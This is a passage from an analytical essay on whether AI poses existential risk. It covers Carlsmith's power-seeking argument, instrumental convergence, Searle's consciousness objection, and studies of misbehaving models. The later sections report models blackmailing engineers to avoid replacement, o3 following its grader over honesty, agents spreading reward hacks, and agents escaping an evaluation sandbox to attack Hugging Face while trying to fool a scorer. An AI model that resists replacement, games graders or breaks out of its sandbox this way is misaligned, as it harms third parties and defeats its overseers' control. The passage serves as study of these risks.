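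Competition makes this more likely. A company or an army may get better results from a system with more autonomy, and rivals then copy the design. Bengio expects this process to favour more autonomous systems even if nobody intends to build a dangerous one.

### The argument in six premises

Examples like these don't show how likely a catastrophe is. Carlsmith tried to estimate this by splitting the argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and giving each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

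1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
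5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

Most of the doubt concerns premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, developers select systems for good behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, which makes hidden flaws likely. But Carlsmith thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that tests would catch many failures before release. Premise 5 is doubtful because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of the end of human control.

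The total is very sensitive to the inputs. Carlsmith's low and high values for the premises give a range from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that the people he discusses the subject with most are heavily selected for being worried about it. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah reports that he put his own numbers into the argument without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later revised to about 4%. The two results are close, but both use the same six premises, so their agreement doesn't show that those premises are the right ones.

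By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a November 2025 letter, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. The two estimates measure different risks, because the later one has no deadline and isn't limited to power-seeking machines. Progress since 2021 makes the first two premises look more likely to be true, now that agents that plan and act for their users are widely used. If both premises were certain, multiplying the probabilities of the other four would give about 10%, double the original figure.

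### Why it might be different in kind

Carlsmith's examples of how a power-seeking system might resist correction include making backup copies of itself, misleading people about its goals and fighting attempts to retrain it. Such a system might also behave well long after release and turn on people only when its chances of success had improved, so good behaviour would be weak evidence of good goals.

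If the system won, nobody could correct the mistake, whereas after most disasters, however bad, people are still in charge of the recovery.

A human purpose also sets some limit on destruction. A dictator usually wants subjects and needs food and breathable air, while a system that calculates pi needs none of these. This limit does not apply to the person in Bengio's first route who wants everyone dead.

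But only some goals are open-ended enough to be dangerous in this way. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or redesigning itself first would be irrational, because it would delay the delivery.

### Do most goals favour seeking power?

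Gallow accuses Bostrom of conflating the claim that power is useful to have with the claim that it is rational to pursue. The second doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet few of them try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Gallow argues that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says a superintelligence could gain power with few drawbacks is already guessing at its desires.

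To test the claim about what is rational, Gallow grants that the superintelligence has desires and that they amount to a random draw from all possible desires, though he thinks people could fairly question both assumptions. Every complete way the world could turn out gets a random score, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected score. Gallow then proves that, in a one-off decision between any two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to seize resources and the other is to leave them alone.

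Biases do appear when there are more options or a series of choices. The agent is somewhat more likely to pick options with more certain outcomes, to keep its present desires in many decisions, and to keep more choices open. For example, an agent with random desires might be able to take the first of five prizes or wait for the others. The first prize is its favourite only one time in five, so the other four times it keeps its choices open by waiting.

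However, an agent that tends to keep its choices open may still risk its survival. Suppose it can take a safe option that leaves no further choices, or play a round of Russian roulette that leads to another choice if it survives. Gallow shows that, other things being equal, an agent with random desires is biased towards roulette. A bias can also raise the probability of an action while leaving it low. People asked to pick a number up to a billion favour round ones, but hardly anyone will pick exactly 500,000,000.

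The mathematics is sound, but the random draw limits what follows from it. Because Gallow scores each outcome separately, the agent is as likely to hate a world in which it has more computers as to like it. The pump system on the farm, by contrast, gives every outcome with a 200-tonne harvest the same score, so more water helps whenever it raises the harvest. People build systems for goals like that, and resources are a means to many of them. But goals that come from training may include some respect for people, in which case it doesn't matter that almost any random goal would be dangerous. Gallow concludes that someone has to find out what desires AI systems are likely to have.

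Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent protects its present goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. Gallow reaches a different result because his agent looks ahead and judges the change by the desires it has before making it. A planning system would presumably look ahead too, so Gallow's version seems more relevant to the risk. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, makes the more basic objection that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and argues that the existing accounts don't support the dangerous form of the thesis.

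### How much power, and how bad a goal?

A system might pursue some power without pursuing enough to end human control. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks the usual arguments don't show that it would pursue that much. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For catastrophe to follow, a machine would have to care so little about people that it would accept their permanent disempowerment to achieve its goals.

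One attempt to prove that machines will seek power is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, a system can end up in one of three states: room A, room B or switched off. There are six ways to assign the values 3, 2 and 1 to these states, and being switched off gets the highest value in only two of them. Under most assignments, therefore, the system does better by avoiding shutdown. The full theorem covers far more complicated environments but depends on the same kind of counting.

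Thorstad points out that a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't show that a system would disempower humanity. He also replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the system can never leave. By Turner's counting, most sets of values now favour going to Dreamland. Either developers have an easy way to make machines safe, or counting states is a poor guide to what a machine will do. The second seems more likely, since any actual system has one set of values, and its training makes some sets much more probable than others.

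The danger also depends on how bad the values are. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. Thorstad accepts that training often produces slightly wrong goals, but he doubts that they will be catastrophically wrong, because language models understand instructions far better than the game-playing programs in the standard examples. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, he got a refusal and an explanation that the model's goal would be to save lives.

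This is a good reply to stories in which a highly intelligent machine misreads a simple request, including Bengio's climate example. It is much weaker against Carlsmith, who expects capable systems to understand what people want and thinks the hard part is getting them to pursue it. What a model says in conversation that it would do is also weak evidence of what it would do with real power, so experiments on how models behave matter more here than either philosopher's intuitions.

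### Machines that did not evolve

Another common objection, made by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun among others, is that people seek power because evolution rewarded it, and machines have no such history. Carlsmith replies that the argument never relied on human nature, because power is useful for achieving goals wherever the goals came from.

A better version of the objection, which Carlsmith takes seriously, is that developers can try to prevent power-seeking, whereas nothing in evolution was meant to prevent it. Bengio thinks developers should keep anything like a survival instinct out of their machines. But if companies and armies keep copying whichever systems do best, competition could bring back some of the traits developers left out.

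Thorstad and Carlsmith disagree about why most people don't chase power. Thorstad thinks most people find world domination unappealing. Carlsmith thinks much of their restraint comes from a lack of easy opportunities, as well as from ethics. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. If Carlsmith is right, a machine that seems unambitious today might become ambitious when power is easier to get. Thorstad's view implies that decent values would hold even then, so the task is to make sure machines have them.

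### What this means for tractability

Engineers usually learn to make things safe by studying failures. In the 2025 letter, Carlsmith warns that safe superintelligence may require rapid progress in a field that "does not allow for empirical iteration on safety-critical failures". Suppose each attempt at a solution has a 30% chance of working. If failures do no lasting harm, five independent attempts give a success rate of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, compared with 30% if the first failure is final.

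This applies only to a failure that ends human control. Carlsmith expected quite a few smaller failures to come first, which is one reason he gave premise 4 a probability of no more than 65%. Those failures will be useful warnings if developers respond to them and the systems that fail early resemble the later ones. A system that can hide its goals might give no warning.

Partial progress would also help, because the estimate multiplies the probabilities of the six premises, and halving any one of them halves the total. Research on goals would lower the probability of premise 3. Companies that refused to release doubtful systems would lower that of premise 4, and people who could detect and stop a misbehaving system would lower that of premise 5. Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, adds that a system's incentive to seek power depends on how easily a takeover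 would succeed. Better defences could therefore reduce the risk even if nobody knew how to fix the goals.

A technical solution would have a great advantage over efforts to change people because it could be reused. Once researchers had a reliable way to give a system harmless goals, developers could apply it to every later system with little extra work, although any flaw in the method would spread just as easily. Nobody can change human motives that way. To reduce the number of people who might build a rogue AI on purpose, Bengio proposes greatly reducing inequality, providing education and mental health care worldwide, and establishing a political system that eradicates war.

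A technical solution helps only if developers use it. Bengio warns that even if researchers knew how to build a safe superintelligence, it isn't clear how to stop others from building an unsafe one, whether from malice or to save time and money. He suggested starting with national regulation and a treaty to ban autonomous systems more capable than GPT-4, a threshold developers passed long ago. Laws and treaties are also the main tools against misuse, and the same governments would have to enforce them.

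## Does pursuing a goal require consciousness?

In his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle argued that only a conscious being can pursue a goal and that machines aren't conscious, so no machine will turn on people by itself and human misuse is the only danger left. His critics all reject the conclusion, but they differ on which premise is false.

### Searle's argument

The Hedgehog Review (2014) explains that Searle separates things that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains and molecules, from things that depend on people's attitudes, such as money and marriage. He puts a machine's computation in the second group. In his view, when a person adds 2 and 2, the addition really happens in that person's mind, whereas a pocket calculator only undergoes electrical changes that count as addition because someone reads them that way. The blog post *Searle almost blows it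 on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) quotes him as writing that what happens in the calculator has "no psychological reality at all."

His case against machine takeover can be set out in six steps:

1. Computation in a machine exists only relative to an observer, so running a program doesn't make a machine conscious.
2. A superintelligence would set out on its own to destroy humanity only if it had a malicious motive.
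3. To be malicious, the motive must be real. It isn't enough for the machine to behave as if it had one.
4. Real motives require consciousness.
5. Computers therefore have no real motives.
6. So they will not set out on their own to destroy us.

The philosopher Preston traces step 1 to the definition of computation in terms of 0s and 1s. Nothing in physics marks a voltage as a 1, so somebody has to decide that it counts as a 1. In a published exchange with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Searle added that books and temperature gauges hold information only because of conscious minds. That may be true, but a boiler wired to a gauge will still warm the room when nobody is reading the gauge.

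Step 4 comes from Searle's wider theory of mind. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of one of his earlier books, he holds that every mental phenomenon is conscious or could become conscious. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which asks whether AI systems can have good or bad lives, notes that some other philosophers think desire, and even knowledge, requires phenomenal consciousness.

Searle accepts that an artificial brain might produce consciousness without brain tissue, just as an artificial heart pumps blood without muscle tissue. But the artificial brain would have to do what a brain physically does, and in his view a program only simulates that.

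He also says that behaviour without consciousness is enough "for many purposes", including flying planes and driving cars, and he finds it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone they can recognise as human. So he accepts that an unconscious machine could hunt people down, and denies only that it would do so because of its own beliefs and desires.

That leaves out cases like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. A person gave it its goal, as with Searle's robots, but no person intended the deaths it causes.

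### Which steps the critics deny

In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) denies step 2, that a dangerous machine needs a malicious motive. He thinks the danger comes from the machine's behaviour. For example, a system that acts to win approval might modify the humans who give that approval, without wishing them any harm.

MIRI gives a real case of harm without malice. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated decisions in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million. Tamlyn Hunt gives a simpler example in Scientific American's *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous* (2023): a nuclear bomb can kill millions without any consciousness. Both examples are true but do little to refute Searle, because that would take an unconscious machine that pursues a goal. A bomb pursues no goal, and people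 decide to drop it, so Hunt's example better supports the argument about misuse.

Bostrom also denies step 2, since his machine that calculates pi could be indifferent to the people it harms. His definition of superintelligence is neutral on consciousness, so he needs no view on step 4. On step 5, he writes in a footnote, which MIRI quotes, that a superintelligence could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something, but that this seems irrelevant to his concerns.

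Russell's reply targets step 3, the claim that the motive must be real. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) quotes his thought experiment, in which you work out from a program's code that running it will destroy the human race, then learn that the program will also be conscious. "Will that change your prediction? Not at all." Learning that the program is not conscious wouldn't change it either. MIRI similarly argues that finding out whether bears are conscious might change how people ought to treat them, but probably not the advice on how to stay safe near one.

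In Russell's example, you already know what the program will do. But nobody can work that out for a large language model by reading the billions of numbers inside it, so people have to predict its behaviour from clues. Consciousness might be one of them, if conscious systems tend to be cleverer or kinder than unconscious ones.

The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the fullest case against step 3 in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* He grants all of Searle's claims about the inner life of machines. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. The answers make sense, but the person understands neither them nor the messages. The argument is about understanding, and Searle has accepted that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain.

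If a person comes to want humanity dead, a computer duplicate of that person must contain some structure that has the same effect on behaviour. Häggström calls this structure a "z-desire", after philosophical zombies, which behave like people but experience nothing.

Chess programs already have z-desires that nobody gave them. A program plays many fast games against itself and keeps the settings that win. It may end up with a strong tendency to put both rooks on the c-file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. Searle could answer that winning was still the programmers' idea and that placing the rooks there is only a means to it. That is true, but the paperclip machine would also kill people only as a means to making paperclips.

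Searle says that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess, because it wasn't conscious of playing. MIRI imagines you trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that could crush you. You would want to know how good it was at winning, and you wouldn't care whether it met the definition of a chess player.

Much of the dispute depends on what "set out" means. An unconscious machine will never set out to destroy us if that requires a conscious purpose, but it could still destroy us. If setting out only requires being goal-directed, step 6 would be reassuring, but nothing in Searle's argument supports that step.

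### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects step 4, that real motives require consciousness. You can predict a chess computer's next move in two ways. One is to trace the electricity through its circuits, which Dennett calls the physical stance. The other, which is far quicker, is the intentional stance, where you assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then work out what it ought to do.

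Dennett defines an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance," a definition that doesn't mention experience. The philosopher Christian List quotes it in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) and applies it to AI. Dennett also points out that humans are made of mindless cells, so having mindless parts can't by itself rule out motives. Searle could reply that brain cells together produce consciousness and computer chips don't. That may be right, but the reply assumes the link between motives and consciousness that Dennett denies.

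List thinks many people will find Dennett's definition too dependent on the interpreter, as if a system became an agent because someone found it convenient to treat it as one. He asks instead whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. This makes the question more like an ordinary scientific one, where evidence could count for or against viewing the system that way.

*AI and World Models* (2026) makes a harsher criticism, and its view of language models is close to Searle's. People instinctively attribute beliefs and feelings to anything that can hold a conversation, and the paper says they are wrong to do so with language models. This is a good reason to distrust the instinct, but it doesn't show whether the predictions come true.

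*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested that by giving models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Models answered 16 questions about each case, such as how likely a patient was to be ill, whether to order a test, and whether to accept a bet at 2:1 odds.

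If one belief lies behind all these answers, a single number calculated from some of them should predict the others. For the most capable models it did, putting cases in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also remained accurate for question forms or subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting their method. Weaker models were much less predictable.

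So the intentional stance seems to work better as models improve, at least for beliefs about yes-or-no questions. The study didn't test goals. The instructions usually told the model what was at stake, such as how bad it would be to miss a sick patient, so the model didn't need a goal of its own. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief shifts as it reasons, so two copies of the same model can end up with different beliefs. A goal would have to be more stable than that to guide a plan lasting for months. None of this would persuade Searle that the beliefs are real, but they don't have to be real to help an operator predict the model.

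### Malice and blame

Searle is more convincing about malice. Someone who hates you is different from a falling rock, even if both would kill you, and it is reasonable to think hatred has to feel like something. If machines feel nothing, it makes little sense to call them cruel or to punish them to make them suffer. Responsibility for harm would then stay with the people who built and used them.

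In human cases too, the danger someone poses often doesn't match the blame they deserve. List notes that judges treat a premeditated crime differently from harm a sleepwalker causes by accident. The sleepwalker may deserve no blame, but the family would still be wise to take precautions, such as locking up the knives.

Even the claim about blame can be disputed. List argues that a system has free will, in a practical sense, if it acts on goals, has alternatives to choose from and controls its actions through its own beliefs and desires. These conditions don't include consciousness, so an unconscious machine might one day have free will in this sense and meet what people often treat as a condition of moral responsibility.

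Floridi agrees with Searle that machines aren't conscious, and also thinks the serious risk is misuse. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), he uses H.A.L. to stand for "Humanity At Large". But he bases his conclusion about misuse mainly on a forecast about technology, that superintelligence is "utterly implausible". He also stresses that machines "no cleverer than a toaster" outperform people at more and more tasks. If a machine can do a task better than a person without understanding it, a lack of understanding won't stop it from pursuing a bad goal effectively.

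### Two separate scales

The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen builds on Russell's point in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, which he revised in May 2026. He puts intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment, on one axis of a graph and phenomenal consciousness on the other. On this graph, to a first approximation, existential risk rises with intelligence and doesn't depend on consciousness. He sets misuse aside because that danger comes mostly from the user.

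VanRullen asks what would happen if a magic wand made today's AI conscious and changed nothing else. The AI would be no more capable than before, so it is hard to see why consciousness would make it a threat to humanity. Capability and consciousness may rise together only in animals. People expect the same of AI because cleverer animals seem to have richer inner lives.

The graph leaves out a third important factor, the system's goals. Two equally intelligent systems could pose very different risks if only one of them respected people. VanRullen accepts this elsewhere in the paper, quoting Bengio's view that a superintelligence's "capabilities and intentions" will matter most.

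VanRullen allows two exceptions. In one, consciousness lowers the risk. Sharing someone's feelings requires having feelings, so a conscious AI might feel empathy for people and avoid hurting them. He reports that at least two AI companies aim to develop artificial consciousness partly for this reason. But he claims only that empathy could help, and he notes that the existential threats so far, such as nuclear weapons, have come mainly from humans, who are conscious.

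In the other exception, consciousness raises the risk because high intelligence depends on it. Some theories link consciousness to general reasoning and to monitoring one's own thoughts. If unconscious machines can't do these things well, their progress will stall, and laboratories racing to build superintelligence will end up building conscious machines, whether or not they mean to. The danger would still come from what those machines could do. VanRullen called current AI low in intelligence, which already looks dated. AI has kept improving quickly with no sign of such a barrier, so if one exists, either AI hasn't reached it yet or machines have become conscious without anyone noticing.

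The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) expects consciousness to make AI harder to control. In an essay for the report *Being Human in 2035*, he warns that conscious systems would have their own interests as well as the ones people give them. He doubts that programs will become conscious just by getting smarter, because he thinks consciousness is rooted in the drive of living things to stay alive. If he is right, VanRullen's hope for empathetic machines is probably misplaced, at least for ordinary computers.

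Erik Hoel's *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes building AI so that no credible theory of consciousness could apply to it. Hoel argues that a system with good grounds to believe it isn't conscious would have no self-centred reason to object to being shut down. It also couldn't conclude that its own welfare outweighs humanity's, as a machine that accepted some forms of utilitarianism might.

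This would remove some of an AI's reasons for resisting people, but not the main reason given in the argument that machine goals are dangerous. The pump system on the farm would disable its off switch to save the harvest, whatever it believed about its own welfare. Hoel acknowledges that an unconscious AI might still resist shutdown for the sake of a greater good, that training could still go wrong, and that people could still use AI in very dangerous ways. His proposal also depends on what a system believes about itself, so a system that wrongly believed it was unconscious would presumably behave the same way for as long as the belief lasted.

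Nobody knows whether AI could be conscious. VanRullen notes that some theories rule it out for programs on ordinary chips, while others allow it if the program organises information in the right way. According to Hoel, one attempt to combine many theories into a single probability can give anything from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions. Engineers can test what a system does, and courts can restrict what people do with it, without knowing whether it feels anything. Work on both risks therefore doesn't have to wait for a theory of consciousness, which might take decades.

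### Would a machine without a conscience ever refuse?

In his summary of Searle, Levine finds it comforting that a computer will have "no objection" if people write its instructions to keep themselves in charge. For anyone worried about misuse, this lack of objection is the problem. Human officials sometimes refuse orders they find cruel. A machine feels neither pity nor guilt, so on this view it has no conscience and will carry out any order.

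The neuroscientist Michael Graziano makes a similar argument in a passage that VanRullen quotes. Graziano thinks consciousness is the root of empathy and that computers without it are "sociopaths". A weakness of this argument is that human sociopaths are conscious, so experience is clearly not enough for a conscience, though it may be necessary.

Refusing an order doesn't require a conscience, although the argument also depends on the assumption that it does. A cash machine refuses to pay out if you enter the wrong PIN, and language models refuse many requests because their developers trained them to. Refusal is a behaviour, so anyone who accepts that an unconscious machine can pursue goals should accept that it can also refuse orders.

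The argument is stronger if it depends on who controls an army's refusals rather than on whether its members are conscious. A ruler can threaten soldiers or lie to them, but didn't design their consciences. Developers largely decide what an AI system will refuse, and someone who controls its training can try to remove those refusals. A ruler with that control could have an army trained to obey every order, whether or not the machines were conscious.

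The same control could make machines safer than people in some respects. A conscript may fire on a crowd because he fears the officer behind him, while every copy of a well-trained system might refuse every time. That would require developers who want the system to refuse, a ruler who can't retrain it, and training that reliably produces what its designers intended. Preventing dangerous machine goals also requires training that is reliable in this way.

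## What AI systems have done that nobody asked for

Training does not yet reliably prevent AI systems from doing things nobody asked for. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at another company, although nobody had told them to attack it. Experimenters had already seen models blackmail people and cheat on tests. People who fear machine goals see such cases as early signs of the danger, but the same behaviour can have quite different causes.

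Suppose a company tells a model to promote its products, and the model threatens an engineer who is about to replace it. There are three main explanations:

- The model has a goal of its own, such as staying in operation, that nobody gave it.
- It is pursuing the task people gave it by means they didn't want. It can't promote anything once it is off, so it tries to stop the engineer.
- It is imitating text. It learned from an enormous amount of writing, in which cornered characters who know a secret tend to use it, and it continues the story in the usual way.

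Evidence that an AI system had a goal of its own would most directly support the view that machine goals are the main danger. Evidence that it pursued an assigned goal by unwanted means would also support that view, because instrumental convergence is a claim about ordinary goals, and the dangerous machine in Bostrom's example is only calculating pi. But people who worry more about misuse could fairly reply that somebody chose the task, and that clearer instructions or closer supervision might have prevented the harm. If the model was only imitating a character, the experiment would be a poor guide to what models do elsewhere, but such behavior could still do harm, since a threat that a model emails while playing a villain still reaches the victim.

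### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In the company's description, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, testers gave the model access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair.

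Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 leading models from several developers, and beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reposts the highlights. Each model worked for an invented company, could read sensitive information and send emails by itself, and had only a harmless business goal. The researchers either threatened to replace the model or changed the company's direction so that it conflicted with the model's goal. In at least some cases, models from every developer acted against the company when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs.

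The strongest objection is that the models were acting out a story the researchers had suggested. The model learns that it is about to be replaced and that the person responsible has a damaging secret, and it has no other way to prevent the replacement. Most readers would expect blackmail to follow, and a model trained to continue text might predict it too. Even if the objection is wrong, the 96% figure doesn't estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, where it would usually have other options and would rarely find such a useful secret.

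One of Anthropic's checks counts against the simplest version of this objection, that the model was playing along with an obvious exercise. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. If it had been playing along, it should have resorted to blackmail more often in the runs it identified as tests. Still, a model's statements about its situation are weak evidence of what drives its behavior, and it could follow the pattern of a thriller without identifying the situation as fiction.

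It is no easier to tell whether a model is pursuing its assigned goal too hard or protecting itself. A model that acts against the company it works for because the company changed strategy, when nothing threatens the model itself, seems to be pursuing its goal too hard. A model that does so because a newer model will replace it might be protecting itself, or it might still be pursuing its goal, since replacement would end its work on that goal.

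### Measuring what a model is aiming at

A better test, without a dramatic story, would change what a system believes about the consequences of its actions. If the system chooses actions for their consequences, its behavior should change too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test for one goal, getting a high score from the grader, which is the automated process that evaluates a model's answers during training. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that aims for a high score behaves exactly like one that aims to do what its developers intend.

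The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good results. The run included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

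| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favoured completion | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap measures how far the model follows the grader when the grader and the developers disagree. In the 9% case, the documents described leaders who wanted the task finished, but the late version still nearly always kept its promise. The model had broken promises about as often before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. Its honesty seems to have depended on which behavior it predicted would score well.

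Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding tests, where the conflict was over minor choices such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. Training made little difference when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership. The researchers also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please each time.

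Imitation is a poor explanation of these results. The documents described what people and graders prefer and left out how models respond, so there was little behaviour to copy. The researchers can't rule out a more plausible explanation, that the documents about the grader were more persuasive in some way nobody noticed. But that alone would not explain why the effect grew during training.

Of the behaviors in these studies, o3's attempts to please its grader come closest to a goal of the system's own, since nobody told it to do so. But they were hardly spontaneous, because the developers' rewards encouraged them. The measure also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. A model protecting another aim would have no reason to behave well once graders could no longer affect it. One that seeks approval for its own sake might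 try to seize control of the scoring, which is the kind of wireheading Bengio worries about.

The evidence comes from coding tasks and from versions without safety training, so it doesn't establish how a released model would behave. But related signs have appeared in the training of newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader, though the instructions didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

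### Cheating that spreads

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. This doesn't take much intelligence. Schneier describes a robot vacuum cleaner that a researcher tried to train not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back.

AI agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. Among agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% when they worked in teams and saw a teammate's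 cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record.

Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 172 agents then saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked "rejected", and 59 of them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Vaid considers two explanations. One is that agents treat acceptance as permission. When lone agents were given a single sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The other is that agents copy code from the record because it works, which would help explain why so many copied a rejected cheat.

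Neither explanation requires the agents to have goals of their own. If acceptance works as permission, the agents were using unwanted means to do a task that humans gave them. The signals about what was unwanted were mixed, since the instructions forbade the trick but the record then showed it being accepted, which would confuse some human employees too. If the record works as a source of methods, the agents were doing something closer to imitation, though they were copying a colleague's code rather than a story.

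It isn't clear how far the habit of cheating carries over. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. That suggests training can make a large difference. But Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

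### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents influenced one another on a much larger scale, and this time they attacked real servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. An unreleased research model caused most of the trouble.

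Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Stuck agents found a way to leave each other messages and then a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and took passwords and some private data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also copied four private code repositories. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police when it learned that OpenAI's models were responsible.

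Staff at METR, which evaluates AI models, and at the research group Redwood Research report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had got by cheating. They attacked to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating in this way, and OpenAI writes that the agents did it all "for no improvement on evaluation score."

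The natural explanation is that the agent did its assigned task by means nobody wanted. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward argues that the agent did what its testers asked, and that its "way out of it was to cheat". Booth cites other observers who call the hack the first real-world case of AI escaping human control. These descriptions are compatible, since a system can escape human control while doing the task someone gave it.

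Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried it out anyway. One wrote in its reasoning that it was "arguably unauthorized", then put the goal first. Schneier explains such hacks by saying that an AI thinks outside the box because it has no concept of the box. That may be true of the vacuum cleaner, but it fits these agents less well. Their behaviour is closer to the failure Carlsmith expects, where the system understands what people want and does something else.

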